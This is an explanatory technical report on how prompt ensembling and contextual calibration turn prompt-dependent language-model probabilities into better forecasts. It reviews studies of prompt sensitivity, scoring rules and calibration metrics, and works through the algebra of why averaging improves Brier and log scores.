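# Prompt ensembling and contextual calibration as estimators of a language model's credence

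## What a prompt-dependent probability is supposed to estimate

Prompt ensembling and contextual calibration are techniques for getting better probabilities from a large language model, a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Both address the problem that the probability a model gives an answer changes when somebody rewords the question, even if the meaning stays the same. Prompt ensembling averages the results of asking the question in many wordings. Contextual calibration runs the model on a prompt with a placeholder such as "N/A" instead of the question, then corrects for any lean towards one answer. Both techniques often raise accuracy, and they often bring the probabilities closer to how frequently the answers are right.

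It is less obvious what the improved number estimates. It could be whether the answer is true, how strongly the model believes it (if models believe things at all), or just how the model responds on average to a certain collection of wordings.

### From a prompt to a reading

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. For a given prompt the network computes a real number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If token k has logit x_k, its probability is

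p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the user chooses. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between tokens and a high one flattens them.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the example question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" Suppose the logit of "Yes" is exactly 1 higher than that of "No". At temperature T = 1, "Yes" is then about 2.7 times as probable as "No". Other tokens also have some probability, so the usual practice is to discard them and rescale, which gives P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = 0.73. The same logits give 0.88 at T = 0.5 and 0.62 at T = 2. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, rescaled the same way for film reviews, where the competing answers are "Positive" and "Negative".

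One can take a model's probability for an answer from its token probabilities, ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the question a hundred times and count how often each answer comes back. A common variant, P(True), shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is true. Each method produces what this report calls a reading, which is the probability that one prompt and one extraction method yield for one answer to one question. A probability obtained with a different wording, temperature or method counts as a different reading.

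A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, and it influences what the agent does. Somebody with a credence of 0.9 in rain, for example, takes an umbrella. Keeling and Street consider several rules for deriving a credence from token probabilities and reject them all. The probability of "Yes" alone is not enough, because "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the proposition. Adding those in still leaves some probability on irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". Rescaling removes "triangle", but it also removes "probably" and "unsure", which do express an attitude to the proposition, and there is no obvious way to combine 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably" into one degree of belief. A rule that solved these problems would still have to pick a wording. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" give different probabilities, and treating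 either one as the correct measure is arbitrary. The rescaled number can still be useful as a reading, but calling it a credence requires a further argument, and Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences at all.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score and the log score are the two standard ways to score a single forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better on both. A forecast of 0.8 for an answer that proves right has a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of 0.22 (using natural logarithms). If the answer proves wrong, the scores are 0.64 and 1.61. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but the log score grows without limit as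 the forecast approaches certainty in the wrong answer.

Under both the Brier score and the log score, a forecaster expects the best result from reporting the probability it actually believes. If an event happens with frequency q and the forecaster always states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. The expected log score is also best when p equals q.

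Statistical calibration and discrimination are two further qualities, easily confused, that can be assessed over many questions. Statistical calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the answers given a probability of 0.7, about 70% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts the answers into bins by probability and averages the gap between the mean probability and the share of right answers in each bin. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing at random gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

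The standard illustration of the difference is a forecaster who always states the overall accuracy. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use it to argue that calibration is not enough. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and the forecaster assigns 0.7 to every answer, all the forecasts fall into one bin with accuracy 0.7, and the calibration error is zero. But the AUROC is only 0.5, because right and wrong answers get the same number. A forecaster who states 0.9 for half of the answers and 0.5 for the other half, and is right at those rates, is just as well calibrated but has an AUROC of about 0.74. The Brier score also differs, at 0.17 against 0.21 for the constant forecaster, which is a reason to look at the Brier or log score alongside the calibration error.

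(Contextual calibration has little to do with the statistical kind. Zhao and colleagues took the word from measuring instruments, in the sense in which one zeroes a weighing scale before use.)

### How far the readings move

The best-known figure for prompt sensitivity comes from the same 2021 paper. Zhao and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 four labelled sentences from film reviews, then a new sentence to label as positive or negative. They tried the four examples in every order while keeping the wording of the prompt fixed. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, barely better than chance, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. Neither increasing the number of examples to as many as sixteen nor using larger versions of GPT-3 reliably reduced the spread.

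Newer models are less sensitive to the choice of prompt, but how much less depends on how their answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates each, to see whether the variation came from the models or the scoring. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first took the option with the highest token probability as the model's answer. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 then ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When they instead let Gemma-2 write out its answer and had a second language model judge whether it matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to about 0.005. They conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of rigid scoring.

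This is fairly convincing as a claim about written answers, since human annotators largely agreed with the judge, but it is much less useful for estimating a probability. The judge only marks answers right or wrong, so getting a probability from the tokens still requires the method whose results varied so widely. Average accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change. In the human annotation of fifty questions per benchmark, Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong under all twelve templates on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. The choice of template therefore determined whether the answer was correct on nearly half of the GPQA questions, even though overall accuracy hardly changed.

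The judge may also be sensitive to how its own prompt is worded, and *JudgeSense* (2026) measures this sensitivity. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent judging prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. This is only a minor caveat to the result of Hua and colleagues, because ten questions is a very small sample and choosing the better of two responses leaves more room for judgment than checking an answer against a key.

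The wording of the answer matters as well as the wording of the question. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in a multiple-choice test with whichever paraphrase of it the model found most probable. For a model with a billion parameters, accuracy on the easier ARC questions rose by about 8 points, and it fell by about 12 when they replaced only the wrong options. Choosing the best of several paraphrases can only help the option being paraphrased, so the direction of these changes was guaranteed and only their size is informative. They found a similar dependence on wording in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

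All these figures are accuracies, which change only when a reading moves far enough to change the answer. Two studies from 2026 measured how much the readings themselves move. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) kept each question fixed and varied the instruction around it in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Across eleven models, the P(True) reading for a question had a standard deviation of about 0.05 on one benchmark and 0.07 on another. The study compared only prompts that led to equivalent answers, so these figures probably understate the variation. Confidence that the models stated in words moved even less, by 0.01 to 0.02. But it also hardly moved when the meaning of the answer changed, so its stability is not much reason to prefer it.

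In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two more recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, on 99 trivia questions. They held each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in different forms, such as the chance of being wrong, which they subtracted from one. The confidence shifted by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. For between 4% and 9% of the answers it shifted by 0.2 or more, and for about as many it crossed a threshold of 0.8. The study is small, and some of the shift for Claude may be sampling noise, because the researchers could not set its temperature and did not repeat the original prompt for comparison. Still, the pattern of shifts of several hundredths, with some much larger, fits what Xia and colleagues found.

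Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, report results suggesting that a prompt's wording can affect a model's output more than the question does. They combined twelve templates with 500 questions from each of several benchmarks and split the variance of the next-token logit between template and question. In nine of eleven open models, all with at most 4 billion parameters, the template explained the larger share. This probably overstates the template's effect on the measured probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so a template that raises all the logits equally would add to the variance in their analysis without changing any probability.

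### Truth, credence and the mean reading

Suppose four prompts ask whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* and the readings are 0.62, 0.71, 0.80 and 0.91. A prompt ensemble is a set of prompts whose readings we combine into a single number, here their average, 0.76. Whether 0.76 is a good estimate depends on the target, the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

The probability might be meant to estimate whether the answer is true. Fincher did direct the film, so the correct value is 1 and the estimate is off by 0.24. By this standard, any change that moves the estimate towards 1 for true answers and towards 0 for false ones is an improvement, even if it uses information that was never in the model, such as labelled examples from elsewhere.

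The target might instead be the model's credence. In the formal treatment of Matta and colleagues, a credence attaches to a whole class of equivalent questions and answers, so paraphrases share one value by construction. They call it latent: nobody can read it off the model's weights, and every number that one can compute is at best an estimator of it. If this model has a credence of 0.7 in the proposition, the four readings are noisy measurements scattered around it. If the credence is 0.95, all four are too low and averaging won't repair that. And there may be no such value, in which case the readings are just the outputs of one function at four different inputs. Matta and colleagues are careful here. They use the credence as a standard to test against and do not assume that any actual model has one. (A prompt can of course also carry evidence, and then a change in credence would be no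 error. Reordering four examples carries next to none.)

The remaining candidate is the mean reading over a stated set of prompts. It is defined once someone specifies the set and the extraction method. For the four prompts above, it is exactly 0.76. For a set of ten thousand, one can average a random sample and calculate the margin of error in the usual way, without knowing the right answers. But the mean describes the set as much as the model. Dropping the prompt that gave 0.62 raises the mean to 0.81, and it is hard to see what fact about the model could make either set the correct one.

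Better Brier or log scores can't show which of these averaging and bias correction recover, because they compare an estimate with the outcome and don't use the model's credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.3 in a true statement. An estimator that returns 0.3 describes the model perfectly and has a Brier score of 0.49, while one that returns 0.76 is badly wrong about the model but gets a better score of 0.06. A good score also doesn't require a belief about the answer. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a formula that used only the difficulty of each question reached a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

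Averaging readings across prompts generally improves their scores. We would expect this if the readings were noisy measurements of a credence that is a decent guide to the truth, because averaging removes noise. But averaging also improves the scores of forecasters who share no underlying belief, so the improvement supports this interpretation only if it is of a kind or size that averaging would not produce without such a belief.

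## Averaging probabilities over paraphrases and demonstrations

In published experiments, averaging over prompts usually improves calibration modestly and has little effect on accuracy. In question answering, expected calibration error often falls by 10 to 20%, while accuracy stays the same or drops by a percentage point or two. Most of the experiments compare the ensemble with a single default prompt, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from averaging.

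### Building an ensemble

Researchers usually generate the variants for an ensemble automatically. In *Calibrating Black Box LLMs with Prompt Variations*, Hua, Svegliato and colleagues had the model under test rewrite each question in several ways, so that "A frameshift mutation is created when" became "The creation of frameshift mutation occurs when". In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) paraphrased the candidate answers and left the question unchanged. They machine-translated each answer into German and back, with ten candidates in each direction. This produced a hundred English versions with many repeats, and they kept the five most frequent.

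One can also change the template around the question or reorder the options in a multiple-choice test. *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023 workshop paper) used both methods and reported better calibration for models tuned to follow instructions. If the prompt contains worked examples, often called demonstrations, each variant can use different examples or the same ones in a different order.

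Reordering can balance out the effects of position, but paraphrasing has no built-in way to balance a model's biases. If a model favours option A in a four-option question whatever answer is there, four prompts that put each answer in each position once will spread this preference evenly over the answers. Similarly, four worked examples have only 24 possible orders, and an average over all 24 doesn't depend on the order, though it still depends on the choice of examples. But if the model leans towards "Yes" under every wording, the average over paraphrases does too.

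The variants should all ask the same question, but this is easy to get wrong. Hua, Svegliato and colleagues give three example variants of "What is the capital city of the US?", one of which is "Where is the capital city of the US located?" Taken literally, this variant asks for the city's location, not its name. That doesn't matter when the options are a fixed list of cities, but it might in an open question. Jiang, Araki and colleagues give the example of Addison, who has practised for months for a driving exam. The correct description of Addison is "devoted", and its paraphrases are "dedicated", "commitment" and "dedication". The last two are nouns and don't fit the question. Neither study describes checking that the paraphrases keep the original meaning.

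Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, filtered their paraphrases for validity and retried with a stricter instruction or a rule-based rewrite when generation failed. A filter should not discard the variants that change the model's answer, because that would remove much of the variation the ensemble is supposed to average over and make the model look more consistent than it is.

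The next step is to compute the answer probabilities for each variant. For multiple-choice questions, these are usually the probabilities of the option letters, rescaled to sum to one. For longer answers, one multiplies the token probabilities along each candidate answer and rescales across the candidates.

The four *Fight Club* readings of 0.62, 0.71, 0.80 and 0.91 can be combined in several ways. Their arithmetic mean, or linear pool, is 0.76. (The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), and averaging those and converting back would give 0.78.) A majority vote counts how many prompts favour each answer. All four favour "Yes", so its share of the vote is 1, but it would also be 1 if every reading were 0.51. Because a vote ignores how strongly each prompt favours its answer, there is little reason to expect it to improve calibration. Another method takes the highest reading for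 each answer and rescales the two to sum to 1. The highest for "Yes" is 0.91 and the highest for "No" is 0.38, so "Yes" gets 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.38) = 0.71, which is lower than the mean. Taking the maximum can produce well-calibrated predictions when the prompts contain worked examples, but it depends entirely on the most extreme prompts, so a single badly worded variant can greatly distort the result.

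The probabilities of paraphrased answers should be added rather than averaged, because the paraphrases are alternative continuations of the same prompt. The probability that the model answers "devoted" or "dedicated", for example, is the sum of the two. Jiang, Araki and colleagues therefore summed over the paraphrases of each candidate and then rescaled across candidates. The choice of word can make a large difference. In the Addison example, "devoted" had a probability of 0.04 and "dedicated" 0.94. These two values and those for the two nouns add up to 1.48, so they have presumably already been rescaled against the other options. Summing partly answers Keeling and Street's objection that the probability of "Yes" leaves out "sure" and "absolutely", provided that the paraphrases mean the same thing.

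### What to compare the ensemble with

The Brier scores of the four *Fight Club* readings are 0.144, 0.084, 0.040 and 0.008, which average 0.069. The mean reading of 0.76 scores 0.058. This is better than the average prompt, but worse than two of the four prompts and much worse than the best. Whether averaging looks helpful therefore depends on the default prompt: it looks like a large improvement over the prompt that gave 0.62, but harmful compared with the one that gave 0.91.

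For somebody deciding whether to average over prompts, the relevant comparison is with the default prompt, and most researchers have made that comparison. The averaged probability can never have a worse Brier score than the individual prompts have on average, so beating the average prompt is little evidence that the method is useful. Beating the best prompt would be impressive, but identifying that prompt requires labelled data.

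Comparing the ensemble with the default prompt mixes two effects. The ensemble may do better because averaging cancels errors, or because the paraphrases are individually better calibrated than the default. To separate these effects, one would also have to report how well a single paraphrase does on average. The default may well be unusual, too, because a person wrote the original benchmark question with some care and the model may have seen it in training.

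### Experiments on question answering

Jiang, Araki and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a version of the language model T5 trained on many question-answering datasets, along with two smaller models. The test data were a group of ordinary multiple-choice datasets, a harder multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and a group of extractive datasets, in which the answer is a span of text in a given passage. The baseline used the original wording of each answer. The last column below shows the calibration error when they kept that wording and fitted a single temperature on labelled questions.

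| Model and test | Accuracy, original → paraphrased | Calibration error, original → paraphrased | Calibration error, temperature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA 3B, ordinary multiple choice | 0.769 → 0.767 | 0.057 → 0.051 | 0.049 |
| UnifiedQA 3B, harder exam | 0.431 → 0.429 | 0.144 → 0.122 | 0.075 |
| UnifiedQA 3B, extractive | 0.401 → 0.393 | 0.114 → 0.114 | 0.107 |
| UnifiedQA 11B, ordinary multiple choice | 0.819 → 0.820 | 0.034 → 0.035 | 0.036 |
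| UnifiedQA 11B, harder exam | 0.485 → 0.484 | 0.107 → 0.092 | 0.098 |
| BART, ordinary multiple choice | 0.632 → 0.624 | 0.090 → 0.084 | 0.064 |
| GPT-2 large, ordinary multiple choice | 0.450 → 0.436 | 0.123 → 0.104 | 0.067 |

Paraphrasing helped most where the calibration error was large to begin with. It made no difference for the 11-billion-parameter model on the ordinary questions, where the error was already small. The extractive datasets were an exception, since their error was large and did not change. The fitted temperature did better than the paraphrases in five of the seven rows, but the paraphrases did slightly better for the larger model on the harder exam. The answers whose probabilities improved noticeably tended to belong to short questions, which were on average a little over half as long as the questions where nothing changed. This may be because the wording of an answer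 has more influence when the rest of the prompt is short.

These models are old and small by current standards. In *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues later varied the question instead of the answer, using prompts such as "Where did {subject} die?" filled in with thousands of names. Averaging over automatic paraphrases again improved calibration and reduced the number of confident wrong answers, but it raised accuracy only for the smaller models.

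Hua, Svegliato and colleagues applied the method to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that outsiders could query but whose weights they could not access. They drew 100 multiple-choice questions from each of nine datasets and compared the mean probabilities over an unstated number of rewordings with the probabilities from the original question. Averaging reduced the calibration error from 0.141 to 0.116 and the Brier score from 0.32 to 0.27, but it also reduced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.62. Temperature scaling alone again did better, with a calibration error of 0.090 and a Brier score of 0.22.

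Using both averaging and a temperature brought the calibration error down to 0.039, more than 70% below the starting point. The paper emphasises this result, which suggests that averaging contributes something that a temperature doesn't. But the Brier score barely moved, from 0.22 with the temperature alone to 0.21 with both. The calibration error also looks better on all 900 questions together than on the datasets one at a time. Across the nine datasets, the average error fell from 0.089 with the temperature alone to 0.057 with both, a real but smaller improvement.

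The most likely explanation for the basic gain is that text-davinci-003 was overconfident. Most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and answers with a confidence near 1 were right only 60 to 90% of the time. Averaging pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle when the wordings disagree. For example, if one wording gives 0.98 and another gives 0.40, the mean is 0.69. A temperature above 1 also pulls probabilities towards the middle, without any paraphrases, but it adjusts all questions with the same initial probability alike, while averaging lowers confidence only on questions where the wording matters. Averaging is therefore more informative if disagreement between wordings is a sign that the model is likely to be wrong.

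If averaging improves calibration by reducing overconfidence, it should not help a model that is already well calibrated, and may make it underconfident. The results by dataset fit this fairly well. Averaging raised the calibration error from 0.037 to 0.047 on the marketing questions and lowered it from 0.195 to 0.138 on the physics questions. But each dataset has only 100 questions, so a difference as small as the one for marketing could easily be chance. So could individual changes in accuracy, such as the drop from 0.72 to 0.65 on nutrition, although accuracy did not rise on any of the nine datasets. Any real loss of accuracy may come from the paraphrases being slightly worse questions, rather than from the averaging.

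(The calibration errors from different studies aren't directly comparable. Both Jiang, Araki and colleagues and Hua, Svegliato and colleagues put the probabilities of all candidate answers into the bins, including the rejected ones, whereas many other studies use only the answer that the model chose.)

### Rephrased instructions for robots

Changes in accuracy complicate all of these results, because an ensemble can change the model's top answer as well as its confidence. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoided this problem. Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, which many of them encode as tokens. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the tokens that the model selected for its first movement, and treated the result as a forecast of whether the robot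 would complete the task. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 rephrasings of each instruction, such as "Lift the black bowl" for "Pick up the black bowl". The robot always acted on the original instruction, so the rephrasings could change the forecast but not the success rate.

Zollo and Zemel ran 500 simulated trials for each set of tasks and compared the mean confidence over the rephrasings with the confidence under the original instruction. They made six comparisons, three with OpenVLA and one with each of three other models. The log score improved in all six. The Brier score and the standard calibration error improved in five and got slightly worse for MolmoAct. The largest gains were for OpenVLA, whose calibration error fell by up to about 40%. Zollo and Zemel also resampled the 20 rephrasings to test how much the results depended on the particular set. OpenVLA's gains hardly changed, but the smaller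 changes in calibration error and Brier score for the other models were more sensitive to the choice of rephrasings.

This is better evidence than the question-answering studies provide that averaging over wordings can by itself improve a forecast, but the choice of baseline allows another explanation. The models had been trained further on these same tasks, probably with the original instructions, so any other wording would have been less familiar and could have lowered their confidence in general. If the models were overconfident, a single rephrasing might then have improved calibration almost as much as the average of 20.

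The 20 readings also may not measure the same thing. Each is the probability of whichever movement the model prefers under that wording, and different wordings can favour different movements. Zollo and Zemel discard those alternative movements and keep only the confidence. They describe the wording as a nuisance variable to average out, which is reasonable for a forecast of success. But the readings may not be repeated measurements of one degree of belief, because the proposition may change from prompt to prompt.

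### When averaging hurts

Xin and colleagues found a case in conformal prediction where averaging made the output depend more on the wording. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a single probability and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. To aim for 90%, the method gives every candidate answer a score that rises as its probability falls, then uses labelled questions to find the threshold below which 90% of the right answers score. For a new question, the set contains every answer that scores below the threshold. The guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the labelled ones. Better scores produce smaller sets.

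They used the open model Qwen3-8B on five multiple-choice datasets with six options per question. When they reworded both the labelled questions and the test questions, averaging over paraphrases made almost no difference. Sets built from a single paraphrase contained 2.47 answers on average, and sets built from the mean over paraphrases contained 2.45. Both included the right answer about 90% of the time. Because the baseline was itself a reworded question, this is close to a direct comparison of an ensemble with a single paraphrase, which the other studies lack.

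In a second test, they set the threshold with the original questions and reworded only the test questions, as users might. Averaging the raw probabilities over six wordings then reduced coverage from 91.4% to 86.1%, below the 90% target. The sets also became less stable. When Xin and colleagues reworded a question, 0.58 answers per question entered or left the set with averaging, compared with 0.36 without it. Accuracy was 65.7% with one wording and 65.5% with six.

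The fall in coverage probably comes from a mismatch between the labelled questions and the new ones. The guarantee for this case requires paraphrases of a reworded question to have the same distribution as paraphrases of the original. If they don't, a threshold that suits the labelled questions won't suit the new ones.

Averaging did make the sets more stable in the method that Xin and colleagues recommend. They trained a small neural network on labelled questions to predict the right answer from Qwen's internal activations, then averaged the network's predictions, rather than Qwen's own probabilities, across paraphrases. Most of the improvement came from the network, which reduced the average set from 2.89 answers to 1.37 even when trained without paraphrases. When the network was also trained on paraphrases, averaging over six wordings reduced the set only from 1.36 to 1.33 answers and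 left accuracy at about 80%. But it made the output less dependent on wording, with 16% fewer answers entering or leaving the set.

### How many prompts are enough

The gains from adding paraphrases flatten quickly. Jiang, Araki and colleagues found that calibration generally improved with more answer paraphrases, but that using more than ten added little, and they recommend five to ten. Xin and colleagues tried two, four and six paraphrases with their trained network, and the average set contained 1.92, 1.86 and 1.88 answers respectively. Giving more weight to paraphrases closer to the original made almost no difference. Using the least favourable paraphrase for each answer made the sets 5 to 15% larger and coverage somewhat higher.

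We would expect this flattening if paraphrases share most of their errors, since each new one then adds little information. The average of a growing random sample of prompts stabilizes whether or not the individual readings reflect a credence, so its stability is not evidence that the average equals the model's credence. A different way of paraphrasing, such as back-translation instead of rewriting by a language model, could give an equally stable average with a different value.

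## Why averaging improves any noisy forecaster

The mean of several probabilities always has a Brier score at least as good as the average of their individual scores. This follows from algebra, so it holds for a model's answers to reworded prompts, strangers' guesses and random numbers alike. We therefore learn very little about a language model from the fact that averaging improves its forecasts.

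### The gain in the Brier score

Take m readings p_1, …, p_m for one question, with mean p̄, and code the outcome y as 1 or 0. The error of each reading is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the outcome:

p_i − y = (p_i − p̄) + (p̄ − y)

Now square both sides and average over the readings. The cross term contains the average of p_i − p̄, which is zero, so it drops out and leaves

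average of (p_i − y)² − (p̄ − y)² = average of (p_i − p̄)²

The left side is the improvement from averaging, which is the members' mean Brier score minus the Brier score of their mean reading. The right side is the variance of the readings, which is never negative and doesn't contain y. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) credits the result to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994).

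Suppose three prompts give readings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.7.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier scores of the three readings | 0.01, 0.09, 0.25 | 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 |
| Average of the three scores | 0.1167 | 0.5167 |
| Brier score of the mean reading | 0.0900 | 0.4900 |
| Gain from averaging | 0.0267 | 0.0267 |

The mean is a much worse forecast if the event doesn't happen, but the gain from averaging is the same. That gain depends only on how much the readings disagree, so it can be calculated before the outcome is known and isn't evidence about what produced the readings. The three numbers could be noisy measurements of a credence of 0.7, or they could have nothing in common. If anything, a large gain is awkward for the view that the model has one stable credence, because it requires prompts that disagree a lot, and averaging would gain nothing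 if every prompt returned that credence.

A larger gain also doesn't mean a better forecast. If the readings had been 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, the gain would have been 0.06, more than twice as large, but the mean would still have been 0.7 and its score the same. The extra gain only offsets the worse average score of the individual readings. As Douven points out in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the identity therefore can't show that making a crowd more diverse makes it more accurate.

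The mean also does not necessarily beat the best single reading. Here the reading of 0.7 does exactly as well as the mean, and if the event happens, 0.9 does better.

The gain over a default prompt, which is what most of the experiments on prompt ensembles measured, has two parts:

default's score − mean's score = (default's score − members' average score) + variance of the readings

If the default is the *Fight Club* prompt that gave 0.62, averaging over the four prompts improves the Brier score by 0.087. Of this, 0.075 comes from the default being worse than the average prompt, and 0.012 comes from the variance between prompts. Neither part requires the model to have a credence, because the first depends on how the default compares with the average prompt and the second on how much the prompts disagree.

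### The log score and accuracy

Averaging also never makes the log score worse than the members' average score, though the size of the gain can depend on the outcome. The curve of −log p is convex (it bends upwards), so by Jensen's inequality its value at the mean of several probabilities is at most the mean of its values at those probabilities. For forecasts of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the gain is 0.028 if the event happens and 0.196 if it doesn't.

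The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to one. With this pool, the gain is again independent of the outcome. The geometric mean of the three probabilities for the event is 0.680, and that of the three probabilities against it is 0.247. These sum to 0.927, so the pooled probability is 0.680 / 0.927 = 0.734. Dividing by 0.927 improves the log score by −log 0.927 = 0.076. Wood and colleagues show that each score with this kind of identity has its own way of averaging, which is the arithmetic mean for squared error and the normalised geometric mean for the log score. The logarithmic pool isn't always the better forecast, since if the event doesn't happen, it scores 1.32, which is worse than the linear pool's 1.20.

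Accuracy has no such guarantee. Suppose three prompts vote on an answer and split two to one. If the majority is right, voting raises accuracy from two-thirds, the average for the three prompts, to one. If the majority is wrong, voting lowers accuracy from one-third to zero, even though the prompts disagree by just as much. Wood and colleagues prove that, for any way of combining answers, the gain in accuracy depends on which answer is correct. This is probably part of why prompt ensembles have improved probabilities more reliably than accuracy.

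### Errors that the readings share

How much error remains after averaging depends on how far the readings err together. Suppose that, across questions, the error of a reading has variance s² under every prompt and that the errors under any two prompts have correlation r. The sum of n errors then has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs², and dividing by n² gives the variance for the mean:

s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

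With r = 0.6 and n = 10, this is s²(0.6 + 0.04) = 0.64s². Averaging ten prompts therefore removes 36% of the error variance, which reduces the typical error by only 20%. If the errors were independent, it would remove 90% of the variance. The variance can't fall below 0.6s² however many prompts one adds, and five prompts already bring it down to 0.68s². This would explain why the gains from paraphrasing flatten quickly.

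If all the prompts have the same average error, the Brier identity implies that the 36% that disappears in the formula is the expected variance of the readings within a question. The readings differ only in the error they don't share, and averaging removes only that part.

Separate models also share much of their error, although how much is hard to measure. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors (probability minus outcome) had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro compares this with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with noise. By the formula above, averaging all three would remove only about 15% of the error variance.

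But the correlation is weaker evidence of shared biases than it looks. Two forecasters who pick probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2, would still have correlated errors on events of which half happen. The outcome enters both errors, so both forecasters are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. The correlation between their errors would be 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, higher than the 0.77 Spiro found for the three models. Spiro's figure does limit how much averaging can improve the Brier score, but it doesn't show that the models make the same mistakes.

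*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or architecture, and when they were more accurate. The paper acknowledges that some wrong answers may be closer to the right one, which would lead better models to choose them.

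When many members share a mistake, a vote can be worse than the best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions, which the paper takes to mean that the models collectively know the answer. This is weak evidence, because fifteen random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

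### Why calibration can get better or worse

Calibration has no guarantee like the one for the Brier score, and averaging can make it worse. Suppose an event depends on two independent clues, each equally likely to be good or bad. The event happens 90% of the time if both clues are good, 50% if one is good and 10% if neither is. One forecaster sees only the first clue and another only the second. If each forecasts 0.7 after a good clue and 0.3 after a bad one, both are perfectly calibrated.

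The average of two calibrated forecasters can be miscalibrated. In this example, each forecaster sees a different clue, which is good half the time, and forecasts 0.7 if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad. When both clues are good, the average is 0.7, but the event happens 90% of the time. When both are bad, the average is 0.3, but the event happens 10% of the time. Averaging therefore raises the expected calibration error from 0 to 0.1, although it improves the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19.

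Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any average giving positive weight to two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. Comparing variances shows why for an equally weighted average. A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals the forecast's variance, so the average's covariance with the outcome equals the mean of the individual forecasts' variances. The average's own variance is smaller than that mean because the forecasts' disagreements partly cancel. Observed frequencies therefore vary more than the averaged probabilities, which makes the average underconfident.

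*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) gives a simulated example where the effect is large. It uses a million cases, each with four possible outcomes and known true probabilities. Each of ten members pairs the cases at random and gives both cases in a pair the average of their true probabilities, which makes every member calibrated. Because each member pairs the cases differently, the ensemble's probability for an outcome ends up roughly halfway between the true probability and 0.25.

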